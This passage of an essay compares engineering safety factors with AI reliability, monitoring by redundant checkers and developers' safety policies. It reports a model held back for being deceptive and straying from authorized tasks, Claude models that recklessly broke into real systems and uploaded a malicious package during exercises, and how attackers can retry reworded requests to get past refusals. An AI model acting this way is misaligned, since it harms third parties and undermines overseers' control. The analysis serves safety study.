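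Several AI systems could also check each other. A commenter who had worked on reliable computer networks noted that engineers know how to build dependable systems from parts that sometimes fail. If three checkers each miss one bad action in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in a billion. But if one in ten of each checker's misses comes from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about one bad action in 10,000, or 100,000 times as many. Copies of the same model, or models trained on similar data, are likely to share blind spots. A solver and a language model have fewer kinds of failure in common, so combining them is more useful than adding a second language model.

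The case for reliability on narrow tasks is strongest where an AI's job resembles that of the Fuzhou beams. A company could specify such a job, test the AI in realistic conditions and reject bad results before anyone relied on them. Many useful jobs are like this. But another commenter warned that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement costs much more than the last, partly because it rules out complicated features and quick changes. A company that needs to release a new model before its competitors has a strong reason to stop improving reliability earlier.

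### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is probably the nearest thing to what Achiam wanted, but the October 2026 revision moved away from detailed instructions. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values, such as honesty and minimizing harm, and much of the detailed advice on style is gone. OpenAI reasons, much as Byrnes does in his point about the company founder, that more capable models will meet more situations that no instruction covers and will have to use judgment.

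The revised document still sets firm boundaries that apply whatever a user wants. It resembles an engineering code that fixes some minimums and leaves the rest to a trained professional. But an engineer's judgment is backed by licensing and a long record of finished buildings, and a new model has neither. A tester can also check whether a rod holds 40.7 kips much more easily than whether a model showed enough care.

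In September 2026, OpenAI also held back a product that failed its requirements, shelving the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

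OpenAI gave up a planned release because the product did not pass, which is how a requirement should work. But the A380's wing test had a stronger basis, because the required factor of 1.5 was a public rule for every manufacturer and anyone could see that 1.45 was too low. OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result, so it could relax the standard if a delay became too expensive.

It can be hard to know the environment, even in a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

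Anthropic put only part of the blame on the faulty setup. It also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt to hide what they did. The barrier around the test was open, and the models did not hold back when they had reason to suspect this, so two safeguards failed together. The false statement that everything was simulated weakened the models' restraint just when the barrier was missing, so the safeguards were not as independent as an engineer relying on both would have assumed.

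The incidents also count against a simple version of premise 4. Each model had a limited task and could have stopped when it was done. The harm came from what the models did while working on the task, and a specification of the final result would not have covered those actions.

### A safety factor for an AI system

Developers' safety policies mostly use thresholds rather than factors of safety. When tests suggest that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the policy requires stronger precautions. A developer can include a margin by setting the threshold below the level that worries it, but outsiders can't tell how large the margin is unless the developer says so.

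The closest thing to a stated safety factor was in the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023. Anthropic planned to test its models each time their effective training compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set its warning thresholds below the dangerous level, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, a model should have triggered a warning before it became dangerous.

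That buffer resembled a safety factor, but it gave Anthropic time to notice a danger rather than measuring how much stress its safeguards could withstand. It also depended on predicting how AI ability grows with computation, which is much less certain than the strength of aluminum. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

More recently, in a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on a forecast leaves a margin of time to prepare, much as a factor of safety leaves a margin of strength, but nobody can say whether that margin is equivalent to a factor of 1.1 or 2.

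A developer could state a proper margin for a narrow task. Suppose an AI system inspects drawings for dangerous faults, and its users can accept at most one miss in 10,000. If it catches every fault in n realistic tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in n. The developer therefore needs 30,000 tests without a miss to show that the system meets the requirement, and 300,000 to show a tenfold margin.

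This calculation works only if the tests resemble the cases the system will meet, and people who want to misuse an AI system will look for unusual ones. Suppose a model wrongly helps with one dangerous request in 10,000. Someone who can try 10,000 independently worded versions has a 63 percent chance of getting help at least once. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of 10 lowers that chance to about 10 percent, but the attacker can restore the original odds by trying ten times as many versions. The engineers who settled on a safety factor of 1.5 never had to allow for loads deliberately aimed at the weakest joint in a wing.
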